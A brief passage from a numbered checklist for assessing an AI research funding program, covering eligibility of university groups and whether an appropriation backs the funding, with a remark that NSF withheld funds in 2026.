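4. Who can receive it, and for what? Check whether a university group can apply without a company as a partner, and whether research on AI itself qualifies or only research that uses AI.
5. What law provides it? Look for an appropriation, and check a year later how much of it the agency awarded, since NSF held back so much in 2026.
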